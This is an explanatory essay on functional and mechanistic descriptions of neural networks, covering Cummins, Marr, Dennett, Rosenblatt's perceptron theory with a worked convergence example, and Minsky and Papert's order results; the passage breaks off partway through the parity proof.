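# Functional and mechanistic descriptions of neural networks, and what each makes visible

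## What is a functional description, and what is a mechanistic one?

A functional description of a system covers what the system does or is for, and leaves open how its parts bring that about. A mechanistic description covers what the parts are, what they do, and how their activities and arrangement cause the system's behaviour. For example, "a device for keeping a room at 20 degrees" is a functional description of a thermostat, and "a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and breaks a contact" is a mechanistic one. Both can be true of the same thermostat.

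Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognisers, can be described functionally or mechanistically, and researchers have disagreed for decades about where to begin. Frank Rosenblatt, who began studying an early kind of network called the perceptron in 1957, started with its physical structure. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert started with the task it was meant to perform. The choice affects what a researcher is likely to find. A researcher can know exactly what a network is for and have no idea how it works. Less obviously, knowing every number in a network may not be enough to tell what it is doing.

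### A network and its smallest part

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and applies a fixed rule to the total. The result is the unit's activation. The activations of one layer of units serve as inputs to the next layer. The activations of the last layer are the network's output, such as a label for a picture or a probability for each possible next word.

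The weights of a large network usually start at random values. An automatic procedure then adjusts them over many examples in whatever direction improves a score, called the training objective. For a language model, this is typically accuracy in predicting the next word of a text.

Take a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either on (1) or off (0). Both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, so the unit's output is 1 if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5, and 0 otherwise. With both inputs off the total is 0; with one on it is 1; with both on it is 2. Only the last total passes the threshold. (Most present networks use a graded rule in place of a hard threshold, but the multiplying and adding are the same.)

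That description lists the unit's parts. We can also describe the unit by its function, which is to detect when both inputs are on. Engineers call such a device an AND gate. This functional description leaves out the threshold of 1.5, and it would be just as true of a unit with weights 0.8 and 0.9 and a threshold of 1.2. It would also be true of a lamp wired to two switches in series, which does no addition. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for cases where different mechanisms carry out the same function. We therefore can't work out the parts from the function alone, but we can calculate the unit's responses from its parts, once we agree which states count as "on".

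### Four things "function" can mean

A print shop could use the unit in a paper cutter, to connect the blade to two buttons set far apart. The blade falls only when the unit outputs 1, so the operator needs a hand on each button.

The unit's *input-output function* is the mapping from its four possible inputs to its outputs. This is the mathematical sense of "function", which doesn't imply a purpose, so even a broken unit has an input-output function.

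Its *causal-role function* is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole cutter. The best-known definition of this sense comes from *Functional Analysis*, by the philosopher Robert Cummins (1975). It applies to a system that has some capacity, such as an assembly line that can turn out a product, and to an analysis that explains this capacity through simpler capacities organised in a certain way. Relative to that analysis, a part has the function of doing φ if and only if it can do φ in the system and the analysis uses this ability to explain part of the whole's capacity. The cutter can cut on a two-handed command partly because the unit's output comes on only when both buttons are down. If the owner also wires that output to a counter, to bill customers by the cut, the unit acquires a second role relative to a second analysis.

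This account could count too many things as functions. The heart's thumping contributes to the noise that the circulatory system makes, yet few people would call noise-making its function. Cummins answered that such analyses vary in value. They are most valuable when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind, so that the whole's capacity is explained mostly by how the parts are organised. A network that translates Portuguese meets both conditions very well, because its units only multiply, add and apply a simple rule.

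A part's *selected-effect function* is the effect that led a selection process to keep it. On this view, the function of hearts is to pump because pumping helped ancestral hearts persist. Ruth Millikan set out a theory of this kind in 1984, using the term "proper functions". She treats these as separate from Cummins's functions and has remarked that his aim was entirely different from hers. Suppose the unit began with weights 1 and 2. The second button alone would then have dropped the blade, and the unit would have been right in three of four cases. A training procedure lowers the second weight to 1, the unit gets all four cases right, and the new weight stays. Whether this is similar enough to natural selection to give the unit a purpose depends on where functions come from.

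The *intended function* is what designers, deployers or users mean a thing to do, which here is to keep fingers away from the blade. If an operator tapes one button down to free a hand, the mapping and the unit's role in releasing the blade stay the same, but the unit no longer protects anybody. Cummins, who set intentions aside for scientific purposes, noted that a thing may be "intended to prevent accidents without actually being capable of doing so". He also allowed that use can give a thing a function even if nobody designed it. In his example, a stone falls on a mosaic in a ruined building, and for centuries the local people tell the time by its shadow. Telling the time is the stone's function, but it does not explain why the stone is there.

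The four senses differ most clearly when something fails. If the second weight decays to 0.4, the largest possible total is 1.4, and the output never comes on. Mathematically, the unit now has a different mapping, and there is nothing wrong with it. On Cummins's definition, a part must be *able* to do whatever its function is, so the unit seems to have lost its function rather than to be performing it badly. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, a later defence of Cummins's approach, disputes that the approach has no room for dysfunction. Intended functions clearly leave room for it, because a thing can fail to do what somebody meant it to do, but the intention has to be stated carefully. The operator's hands are safe now that the cutter never runs, but the engineer will still call the unit faulty because she also meant the cutter to cut.

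Arguments about language models often slide between these senses of "function". "Its function is to predict the next word" is roughly true as a description of the mapping, since the outputs are probabilities for next words. It is also true of the training objective for most of such a model's training. It needs an argument if it is a claim about selected effects, and it is false if it is a claim about what an airline intends its booking assistant to do.

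### What makes a description mechanistic

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Activities are what the entities do. In one of their examples, a nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules that diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing its electrical state. If an account runs A → B → C and nobody can say what activity the second arrow stands for, the explanation is incomplete. They regard a description purely in terms of inputs, outputs and changes of state as impoverished because it omits whatever produces the changes.

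Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Explanation* defines a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" in virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. In their example of the heart, the chambers contract and relax, the valves stop blood flowing backward, and the timing of these operations matters as much as the parts do. They also worry that describing mechanisms in terms of start and finish favours linear processes, whereas a mechanism inside a larger one responds continuously to its surroundings. This worry partly applies to neural networks. A single pass through a simple layered network runs from input to output, but a chatbot's program feeds each word it produces back in as input for the next. Neither definition is meant as a strict test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers in this tradition have generally declined to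 give necessary and sufficient conditions.

The threshold unit fits both definitions. The entities are two weighted connections, an adder and a comparator. The activities are multiplying, adding and comparing, and the comparing has to come last.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen use the word "function" in their definition of a mechanism. Machamer and colleagues call the role of an activity in a mechanism its function, and define that role relative to a context that somebody considers important. Both rely on function because a researcher has to say what phenomenon she wants to explain before she can say which parts belong in the explanation. An explanation of how the cutter cuts, for example, would leave out the unit's plastic casing. Mechanistic descriptions therefore regularly use causal-role functions. They don't need selected-effect or intended functions, which are the subject of most of the disagreement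 between the two approaches.

A complete list of weights is not yet a mechanistic explanation either. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, point out that one could in principle write out a whole language model as an enormous formula, but that the formula alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for treating "it only predicts the next word" or "it only multiplies matrices" as if it settled a question about causes. They ask for intervention, which means deliberately changing a part to see what it causes. On the account of causation they adopt, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, with everything else held fixed. If we hold both of the unit's inputs on and set the second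 weight to 0, the output goes from 1 to 0, so the weight is a direct cause of the output. In a large network, researchers do the same with whole groups of units and connections.

### Voltages or weights?

The phrase "the physical causal structure of a network" is ambiguous. It can refer to the voltages in the transistors and memory cells that run the network, or to the weights and activations those voltages encode. When a network is moved to another maker's chip, its weights stay the same even though the voltages change. Retraining it on the original chip changes the weights without changing the transistors.

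Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, nearly always concerns the weights and activations. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define its mechanistic branch as the study of networks' inner computations and their translation into "human-understandable algorithms". They describe a network as a graph whose nodes are neurons (units) and whose edges are weighted connections, without reference to the transistors in the hardware. They treat a circuit as a smaller graph within the network that carries out a coherent piece of computation.

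A weight is a number stored in memory cells. An engineer can alter it and watch the behaviour change, so it counts as a cause on an interventionist account. But it is already an abstraction from the electronics. A diagram of the weights gives a mechanistic description of a chatbot, yet a chip designer could fairly call it a functional description of her chip, since it leaves open how the hardware stores and multiplies the numbers. Whether the diagram is mechanistic or functional therefore depends on which system one is trying to describe.

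### Marr's levels

The best-known scheme of this kind in cognitive science comes from David Marr, who worked on vision. Marr held that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels. The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device represents information and the steps it uses to transform it. The implementation level covers the hardware. Marr illustrated the levels with a cash register. It computes addition, which is appropriate because the rules people accept for combining prices (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference) are the rules of addition. Its algorithm might add decimal digits and carry, and its hardware might be gears or transistors.

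For the cutter, the computational level covers what it detects (two pressed buttons) and why it requires two (operators have two hands). The algorithm represents "on" as 1, adds the inputs, and compares the sum with 1.5. A different algorithm would check the first button, stop if it is off, and otherwise check the second. Either algorithm could run on many kinds of hardware.

The computational level is clearly functional, but it is richer than an input-output function because explaining why a device computes something involves the world outside it. The implementation level is mechanistic in the chip designer's sense. The middle level is harder to classify because an algorithm is abstract compared with a chip, yet interpretability researchers hope to recover algorithms when they call their work mechanistic.

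Philosophers also disagree about the top level. Rusanen and Lappi, in *The Limits of Mechanistic Explanation in Neurocognitive Sciences*, argue that it is not mechanistic and that it explains things in its own right. In their view, one can properly explain why some nerve cells have the wiring they do by saying that the wiring computes a certain quantity. They are arguing against Gualtiero Piccinini, who considers computational explanation one kind of mechanistic explanation. Bechtel and Shagrir, in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, keep all three levels as different perspectives on one mechanism. In their version, the computational perspective shows what a mechanism *needs* to compute in its environment and may fail to compute, a possibility that a bare mapping does not include.

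Marr did not expect every system to have a clear middle level. He thought that in some systems many processes act at once and their "interaction is its own simplest description". Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, includes neural networks among these systems and borrows the phrase "mathematical glass box" for them, because every operation can be inspected but inspection does not reveal how the network reaches its decisions. This view may be too pessimistic, since Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report promising circuit findings in both small and more complex networks, although they concede that most of the work so far achieves only parts of the goal.

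### Dennett's stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways to predict what a device will do, whereas Marr's division concerned how to understand one. His example was a chess computer. From the physical stance, one works out its next move from its physical state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one relies on knowing the program, or what each component is for, and assumes that everything works as designed. From the intentional stance, one treats the machine as a rational player and asks what the best move would be, given its goals and information. Dennett thought a person could switch freely among the stances, as an opponent, a redesigner or a repairman. But because the design stance assumes that nothing is broken, one can predict a malfunction only from the physical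 stance.

Dennett's physical and design stances correspond only roughly to mechanistic and functional description, respectively. A radio engineer's wiring diagram, one of his examples of the design stance, shows resistors and transistors, each with its task. It is a functional description of each component and also a mechanistic description of the radio.

Dennett's scheme fits trained networks even less well, because it suits machines that people designed part by part. Engineers design a network's layout and training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights. Someone can predict the network's output by working through those weights by hand, provided the chip works properly. This resembles the design stance because it follows the program, but Dennett ties that stance to knowing what the parts are for, and training doesn't specify what each weight is for.

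The intentional stance is functional in a loose sense, because it refers to goals and information and ignores the parts. It is useless for the two-input unit. Saying that the unit "wants to keep the operator's hands safe" adds nothing to the list of four cases, and it gives the wrong prediction once somebody has taped a button down. For systems as complex as Dennett's chess computer, the intentional stance may be the only practical method. Zerilli goes further and argues that an explanation in terms of something like beliefs and desires is often enough to judge whether an automated decision was justified, provided that the explanation tracks the system's behaviour.

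### Which description for which question

For the unit in the paper cutter, the division of labour looks like this.

| Question | Answer | Kind of description |
|---|---|---|
| Which output goes with which input? | On when both buttons are down, otherwise off | Functional (input-output), though one can calculate it from the parts |
| Why did the output come on just now? | 1 + 1 = 2, which exceeds 1.5 | Mechanistic |
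| What if the threshold fell to 0.5? | Either button alone would drop the blade | Mechanistic |
| What could replace the unit? | Anything with the same four responses, such as two switches in series | Functional (input-output) |
| Why does the cutter have such a unit? | To keep the operator's hands clear | Functional (intended) |
| Is a unit that never comes on faulty? | Yes, if the engineer meant the cutter to cut | Functional (intended) |
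| What should a repairer change? | The second weight, which has decayed to 0.4 | Mechanistic, once somebody has settled that there is a fault |

The question "Why are the weights 1 and 1?" doesn't fit neatly into the table. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates constitutive explanations, which break a capacity down into the organised parts that produce it, from etiological ones, which trace how the capacity came to exist. The weights have a causal history, but most of it happened outside the finished unit. An engineer may have set the weights in one unit by hand, while training may have produced the same weights in another. Inspecting the two units would not reveal which was which, yet on a selected-effect account they could still differ in function.

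## What did Rosenblatt's perceptron theory find by starting from physical structure?

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, asked how a nervous system stores what it has sensed, and how the stored information affects its later behavior. He started from a rough picture of nervous tissue, in which many simple cells are connected largely at random and activity leaves lasting changes. He then worked out mathematically what such a system could learn. In a later book he called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model". Nagy (2011), in *Frank Rosenblatt, my distinguished advisor*, a talk by a former student, applies this view to the Mark I, a physical perceptron with 400 sensory units, 512 association units and 8 response units. Commercial machines had already been reading letters for several years, and the Mark I was interesting because it learned to read them from corrections.

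### How the 1958 perceptron works

In the simplified version that Rosenblatt analysed, a picture falls on a retina of sensory units, each of which is on if light reaches it and off otherwise. The retina feeds a layer of association units, or A-units. Each A-unit has fixed numbers of excitatory and inhibitory connections from points scattered at random over the retina, and training never alters these connections. The unit adds one for every lit excitatory point, subtracts one for every lit inhibitory point, and fires if the total reaches its threshold.

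Each response unit receives impulses from its own large, random set of A-units. Rosenblatt called the strength of an A-unit's impulses its value, and learning changes only this value. When a picture appears, the response unit with the strongest input gains a slight advantage and suppresses its rivals by shutting off the A-units outside its own set. At first, the winning response is random.

The experimenter then reinforces the response she wants by forcing it, for example response 1 for squares and response 2 for circles, and the A-units active at that moment gain value. The next time a similar picture appears, many of the same A-units fire, and their stronger impulses make the same response more likely. In a variant, she lets the perceptron respond freely and applies positive or negative reinforcement afterwards.

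Rosenblatt compared three rules for how A-units gain value. In the alpha system, an active A-unit gains a fixed amount and keeps it. In the beta system, each response unit's set of A-units gains value at a constant total rate, and the active units share the gain. In the gamma system, active units gain what inactive ones lose, so the total never changes. When the number of training pictures varied at random from one response to another, gamma did best and beta worst, because the beta system's growing totals amplified small accidental differences.

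Nobody assigns a function to any A-unit. An A-unit with two excitatory connections, no inhibitory ones and a threshold of 2 is an AND gate, like the unit in the paper cutter. But the two points connected to it may lie in opposite corners of the retina, and no engineer would have asked for a device that detects that pair.

### Starting from a function or from a class of systems

Rosenblatt's *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) named two ways of modelling a brain. In a monotypic model, the theorist chooses a psychological function in advance, designs a circuit of neuron-like parts to compute it, and compares the circuit with the brain, hoping to find a resemblance. Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch, for example, designed a network to standardise the size and position of an image before comparing it with stored quantities. In a genotypic model, the theorist writes down rules that generate a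 whole class of physical systems, then finds out by analysis or experiment which functions its members can perform.

A monotypic modeller therefore starts with a functional description and looks for a mechanism to fit it. A genotypic modeller starts with an incomplete mechanistic description, which fixes the kinds of parts and the statistics of their connections but leaves the actual wiring open. Rosenblatt thought heredity also leaves the wiring open. He supposed that genes supply biases and prohibitions for the growth of a brain, and that an enormous number of different wirings satisfy them equally well.

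He granted that the monotypic programme was logically sound. It had also produced an important theorem, that networks of on-off units can carry out any operation that one can define strictly in a finite number of words. But he thought its progress had become trivial, and he gave five reasons:

1. The approach needs essentially complete knowledge of what an organism does in response to what, and nobody had this for any species.
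2. The circuits matched real nervous systems poorly. They often needed too many neurons and too much precision, and in some of them a single wrong connection could stop the whole system.
3. They yielded no general laws of organisation. A great variety of circuits can compute the same function equally well, so designing one mostly confirms that such a circuit can exist, which theorists already knew.
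4. They predicted little. Further analysis of a finished circuit reveals hardly anything beyond the functional description that the theorist began with.
5. Nobody could test them in detail, because no technique could trace connections in nervous tissue precisely enough.

The second and fifth complaints are about brains, and they are much weaker for an artificial network, where anyone with access to the weights can read every connection. The fourth seems too strong even for brains. An engineer can predict what will happen if one weight decays from the wiring of the paper cutter's unit, but not from the words "AND gate". The third complaint matters most for the genotypic approach, because that approach is meant to provide laws that hold for many wirings at once, which monotypic models lack.

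### Learning curves from two probabilities

The 1958 analysis rests on two quantities. P_a is the expected proportion of A-units that a picture of a given size activates. P_c is the probability that an A-unit responding to one picture also responds to a second one. Both follow from the number of connections per unit, the threshold, and the areas and overlap of the pictures, without any measurement of behaviour.

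Suppose every A-unit is an AND gate connected to two random points on a very large retina, and a picture lights 30 per cent of the retina. The probability that both of a unit's points are lit, P_a, is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so about 90 units in 1,000 fire. If a second picture contains 60 per cent of the first picture's lit points, the probability that a unit that fired for the first picture also fires for the second, P_c, is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the second picture contains only 10 per cent of those points, P_c is 0.01. If the two pictures are unrelated and the same size, the second contains about 30 per cent of the first's lit points, so P_c is about 0.09, the same as P_a.

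Inhibitory connections add more cases to the sum. For a unit with three excitatory connections, one inhibitory connection and a threshold of 2, and a picture that lights a quarter of the retina, P_a is about 0.12. Rosenblatt found that when excitation and inhibition roughly balance, P_a hardly depends on the size of the picture. This matters because a perceptron learns well only when P_a is near its best value.

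For the probability that the perceptron prefers the correct response to a given rival, after n training pictures for each response, he derived one general approximation:

P = [1 − (1 − P_a)^N] × Φ(Z), with Z = (c₁n + c₂) / √(c₃n² + c₄n)

N is the number of A-units connected to one response but not the other. The factor in square brackets is the chance that at least one such unit responds to the test picture. Φ(Z) is the area under the normal curve to the left of Z, so it is 0.5 when Z is 0. The four constants depend on the network's physical parameters and the pictures.

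Two kinds of environment give very different curves. In the first, the pictures are random scatterings of dots, which the experimenter divides arbitrarily between the responses. Here c₁ is 0, and in the simplest case c₃ is 0 too, so Z shrinks as 1/√n, and quadrupling the number of pictures halves it. The perceptron at first recognises its training pictures better than chance, but as its memory becomes crowded, its performance falls towards chance. For pictures it has never seen, c₂ is also 0, so it can only guess.

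In the second environment, the pictures fall into classes such as squares and circles, and c₁ is no longer 0. As n grows, Z approaches c₁/√c₃, and c₂ ceases to matter. Since c₂ was the only difference between old and new pictures, the perceptron becomes equally good at both. This limit is better than chance only if P_c averages more than P_a for pictures in the same class and less than P_a for pictures in different classes. For the AND-gate units, this roughly means that two squares should overlap more than unrelated pictures would, and a square and a circle should overlap less. Rosenblatt reported that most simple geometrical shapes can meet the condition if the parameters are well chosen, and that simulations on an IBM 704 had confirmed the theory's main predictions.

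Rosenblatt concluded that learning, discrimination and generalisation could be predicted "entirely from six basic physical parameters". These are the numbers of excitatory and inhibitory connections per A-unit, the threshold, the share of response units to which an A-unit connects, and the numbers of A-units and response units. Rival theories of learning instead took their constants from behaviour in one situation and used them to predict behaviour in another. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because the constants in Rosenblatt's theory also depend on the environment, and his formulas for pictures grouped into classes contain variances that he could not derive and proposed to treat as empirical.

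### Similarity depends on the network and its surroundings

Rosenblatt asked which pictures a given perceptron treats alike, whereas someone designing a circuit to recognise squares must first define what makes two pictures count as squares. The simplest perceptrons treat pictures alike when they overlap on the retina. Rosenblatt showed that nothing such a perceptron learns from two shapes in one half of the retina carries over when it is tested in the other half. He described its generalisation as an approximation to identity and denied that it recognises similarity at all.

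The arrangement of the retina doesn't matter to the perceptron. If somebody shuffled the sensory units at random and scrambled the pictures in the same way, the perceptron would perform exactly as before. A pattern that a person sees as a square has no special status for the network, except through the patterns that tend to occur together in its environment.

An extra layer can change which images count as similar. In one design, each second-layer unit fires if any of m first-layer units fires, and the connections of those m units are shifted copies of one random pattern. Rosenblatt calculated the results for a square that covers a quarter of an infinitely fine retina. With m up to 4, the network generalised from the square more strongly to random dots than to a shifted square that did not overlap the original. From m = 5 onwards, it generalised more strongly to the shifted square. The theorist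 built this similarity between shifted images into the wiring.

Rosenblatt and his colleagues H. D. Block and Bruce Knight also analysed a version in which the network acquires such a notion. A connection grows stronger when the unit at one end is active just after the unit at the other, and all connections slowly decay. Physical objects persist and move smoothly, so successive pictures usually show the same thing. In a worked example with three pictures, the first two often followed each other and the third rarely followed either. By the end, the first two activated the same second-layer units, while the third remained distinct. With suitable parameters and a suitable order of presentation, a network of this kind can divide its environment into *any* two classes.

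Rosenblatt drew some tentative laws from these cases. As the retina grows, a finite network's tendency to treat a random pattern and its shifted copy as similar weakens, and in the limit it vanishes. The tendency does not vanish for coherent shapes such as squares. Raising the thresholds of the A-units confines generalisation more strictly to similar pictures. He found the same effects whether the similarity was built in or learned, and whether or not units in the same layer were connected to one another.

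### Sutherland's objection

The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that neurons that are often active together become linked into assemblies, and that the exact circuits differ from person to person. Rosenblatt quotes a criticism of this theory by N. S. Sutherland that applies equally to perceptrons. Sutherland argued that if different people use different circuits to classify a shape, nobody can ever predict behaviour in detail from a detailed model of the underlying system, so Hebb's theory would imply that the explanation he was looking for is impossible.

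Rosenblatt replied that this overlooks how a statistical substrate can produce nearly deterministic phenomena, as in statistical mechanics. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without knowing the path of any molecule, because the irregularities of so many molecules almost cancel out.

In a perceptron with 1,000 AND-gate units and P_a at 0.09, the number that respond to a picture is typically within about 9 of 90, a variation of 10 per cent between wirings. With 100,000 units, it is typically within about 90 of 9,000, or 1 per cent. Rosenblatt's calculations for the signal that reaches a response unit have the same form. The signal's average and variance both grow in proportion to the number of A-units, so its typical deviation grows only as the square root of that number. If the average signal over the class of networks has the right sign, then in a large enough network the actual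 signal almost certainly has it too. One of his theorems states this for a finite set of pictures and a given course of training. Without knowing which network will be drawn, one can bring the probability that it gets every such picture right as close to 1 as one likes by making the perceptron large enough.

The reply works for quantities that average over many units, such as error rates and learning curves. It doesn't explain the particular circuit by which one network tells a square from a circle, which may be what Sutherland had in mind when he spoke of a detailed model. Whether the reply works also depends on the network's size. Rosenblatt warned that in a small perceptron with many layers, chance may leave one layer with no active units, and then every later layer is inactive too, whatever the law for the class predicts. He also conceded, based on evidence of inherited, precisely placed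 connections, that brains must combine specific wiring with statistical structure, in proportions that nobody knew.

### The convergence theorem

The 1958 theory gives probabilities for forced training. The best-known result of perceptron theory is a guarantee about a different procedure, error correction, in which the trainer changes the weights only after a wrong response. Rosenblatt proved that if *some* setting of the adjustable weights classifies all the pictures correctly, error correction finds such a setting after finitely many corrections. This holds for any starting weights and any order of the pictures, provided that each picture keeps reappearing.

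Early versions of the proof were hard to follow. In *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, Novikoff (1963) recalled that unclear statements of the theorem had once made "reasonable men" doubt it. He offered a proof that he hoped was short enough to end the series of refinements. His argument gives a simple limit on the number of corrections, which *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) states in its usual modern form.

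Each input is a list of numbers x, here the outputs of the A-units, and its correct class is y = +1 or −1. The weights w start at zero. The response is correct if y(w·x) is greater than 0, where w·x is the weighted total. After an error, the trainer adds yx to w. Let R be the largest Euclidean length of any input. Suppose some weights w*, with Euclidean length 1, classify every input correctly, with y(w*·x) always at least some positive number γ, called the margin. Then the trainer makes at most (R/γ)² corrections.

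The proof compares two ways of measuring w after T corrections.

- Each correction adds y(w*·x), which is at least γ, to w·w*. After T corrections w·w* is at least Tγ, and since w* has length 1, the length of w is at least Tγ too.
- Each correction changes the squared length of w by 2y(w·x) + |x|². The first term is zero or negative, because a correction happens only after an error, and the second is at most R². After T corrections, the length of w is therefore at most R√T.

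So Tγ ≤ R√T, which gives T ≤ (R/γ)². The weights have to grow at least in proportion to T and at most in proportion to √T, and both can hold only until T reaches this bound.

The OR task is a small example. The output should be on if at least one of two inputs is on. A third input, always 1, lets the unit learn its threshold. The trainer cycles through the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) and counts a total of exactly 0 as an error. The table lists every correction, with the weight of the constant input first.

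| Correction | Input pair | Correct output | Total before correction | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) | Off | 0 | (−1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0,1) | On | −1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 3 | (1,0) | On | 0 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 4 | (0,0) | Off | 1 | (0, 1, 1) |
| 5 | (0,0) | Off | 0 | (−1, 1, 1) |
| 6 | (0,1) | On | 0 | (0, 1, 2) |
| 7 | (0,0) | Off | 0 | (−1, 1, 2) |
| 8 | (1,0) | On | 0 | (0, 2, 2) |
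| 9 | (0,0) | Off | 0 | (−1, 2, 2) |

With the final weights, the totals for the four pairs are −1, 1, 1 and 3, so all four outputs are right and the weights stop changing. The unit now has two weights of 2 and, in effect, a threshold of 1. The longest input is (1, 1, 1), so R² is 3. The best possible margin is 1/3, which the weights (−1, 2, 2) give when divided by their length, 3. The limit is therefore 3 × 9 = 27 corrections, and the trainer needed 9. Rosenblatt likewise called the bounds from his own proof generally poor estimates of the actual number of steps.

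*Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) credits Novikoff with the first limit of this kind to depend on the margin. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the limit doesn't include the number of weights. It is therefore the same for a perceptron with a million A-units as for one with ten, if R and γ are the same. *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026) uses the same method of proof for several perceptrons that sort inputs into more than two classes. For one of them, each mistake guarantees progress of only γ − αR, where α is a setting of the learning rule, so the proof needs a margin greater than αR.

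The theorem applies to every perceptron that follows the rule, whereas the argument from statistical mechanics applies only to most large perceptrons. The theorem is not specific to any task, but it depends on the physical rule for changing weights. Rosenblatt showed that a gamma system, in which some connections gain only what others lose, may be unable to reach a solution even when one exists, although the gamma rule had performed best in the 1958 comparison. Someone who knew only the task would have no reason to expect this difference between learning rules.

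### Where the task came in

The correct outputs in the table come from the definition of OR, not from the perceptron, and the trainer had to know them before she could correct anything. The standard also came from outside the perceptron in the 1958 experiments, where the experimenter forced the desired response and "correct" meant whatever she had reinforced.

Rosenblatt always treated a perceptron as part of an experimental system that included an environment and something or someone to apply the reinforcement. He admitted that the trainer must generally know in advance the discrimination that the perceptron is supposed to learn, and compared this part of the theory to a *deus ex machina*. When he removed the trainer's knowledge and reinforced every response, right or wrong, the simplest perceptrons usually ended up giving the same response to every picture, or else divided the pictures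 at random.

Rosenblatt also relied on function when he chose what to measure. He tested perceptrons for discrimination, generalisation, the detection of figures against a background and other abilities from a list he took from psychology. When he called certain numbers of connections optimal, he meant optimal for a task such as telling horizontal bars from vertical ones.

The genotypic approach therefore still involved function, but it kept the task out of the wiring. A monotypic designer builds the task into the circuit, so each new task needs a new circuit. A trainer could teach one of Rosenblatt's networks several classifications of the same pictures without rebuilding it, which let Rosenblatt ask what a physical organisation contributes whatever the task. The networks that learned from the order of events came closer to having no task at all, because no trainer specified which pictures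 belonged together, although the theorist still chose the learning rule and the sequence.

Rosenblatt also sketched a perceptron that would supply its own reinforcement. A built-in detector would measure a "discomfort level", though someone would still have to decide which conditions counted as discomfort. Small random changes to the connections would fade unless the discomfort fell soon afterwards. Preliminary simulations suggested that this could work reasonably efficiently.

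The convergence theorem applies only if a solution exists, which leaves open the large question of when one does. Rosenblatt knew that for a perceptron of fixed size, the chance that a solution exists for a randomly chosen classification falls to zero as the number of pictures grows. But few of the classifications that interest people are random. He listed several problems for future work, including how to determine how likely a perceptron from a given class is to have a solution to a *given* problem. This requires analysing the problem as well as the class.

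## What did Minsky and Papert find by starting from the task?

At MIT, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked which problems a perceptron can solve at all, a question Rosenblatt had left open. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) remarked that researchers knew a good deal about how perceptrons learn what they are able to learn, but that the large literature seemed to contain nothing on the limits of that ability. Minsky and Papert (1969) devoted a book, *Perceptrons*, to the question. They first chose a task, such as telling whether a figure is all in one piece, and then worked out what any perceptron would need to perform it.

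### The order of a task

Minsky and Papert treated a task as a predicate, a statement that is true or false of a given picture, such as "the figure is convex" or "the number of black points is odd." The picture is a set X of black points on a retina R, which has |R| points.

A perceptron, on their definition, decides by weighted vote. It has a set of partial predicates φ, which correspond to Rosenblatt's A-units. Each depends on some of the points and has the value 1 or 0. The perceptron accepts the picture if the total of these values, weighted by the numbers α, exceeds a threshold θ:

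ψ(X) = 1 if and only if Σ α_φ φ(X) > θ

Without limits this scheme is trivial, because one partial predicate could compute the whole task and the vote could just copy its value. So Minsky and Papert limited how many points of the picture each partial predicate may depend on. The *order* of a predicate is the smallest k for which some weighted vote of partial predicates, each depending on at most k points, gets every picture right.

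Some tasks that look demanding have a low order. A figure is not convex if a white point lies on the line between two black ones. A perceptron can check each such triple of points with a partial predicate and accept the figure if none of them comes on, so convexity has order 3 at most. The predicate "exactly M points are black" has order 2. The perceptron adds 2M − 1 for every black point and subtracts 2 for every pair of black points. With n black points the total is M² − (n − M)², which reaches M² only when n equals M. Recognising the outline of a square takes order 3, although checking for equal sides might seem to need at least four points at once.

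This definition covers every choice of weights and partial predicates up to a given size, so it doesn't depend on a training procedure. If a task has order 10, no perceptron whose units each take input from 9 points can perform it, however long it is trained.

### Exclusive-or

A single threshold unit wired straight to its inputs is a perceptron of order 1. Exclusive-or is the task of coming on when exactly one of two inputs is on, as a staircase light does when it has a switch at the top and another at the bottom. Suppose that a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ could do this. Its four cases would require:

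1. Both inputs off: 0 ≤ θ
2. Only the first on: w₁ > θ
3. Only the second on: w₂ > θ
4. Both on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last line, so no such weights exist. The convergence theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that a solution exists.

Adding one partial predicate, the product x₁x₂, removes the difficulty. The product is 1 only when both inputs are on, so the AND unit from the paper cutter can compute it. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ comes to 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four cases, so exclusive-or has order 2.

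### Parity

Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the task of telling whether the number of black points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that the order of parity is |R|, the number of points in the retina, which means that at least one partial predicate has to depend on every point.

The proof uses symmetry. It begins by rewriting the perceptron in terms of masks, which are partial predicates that equal 1 when all the points in a certain set are black. Any perceptron can be rewritten this way without increasing its order.

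- Parity stays the same when somebody shuffles the points of the retina. If a perceptron computes parity, then so does every version of it with its points shuffled.
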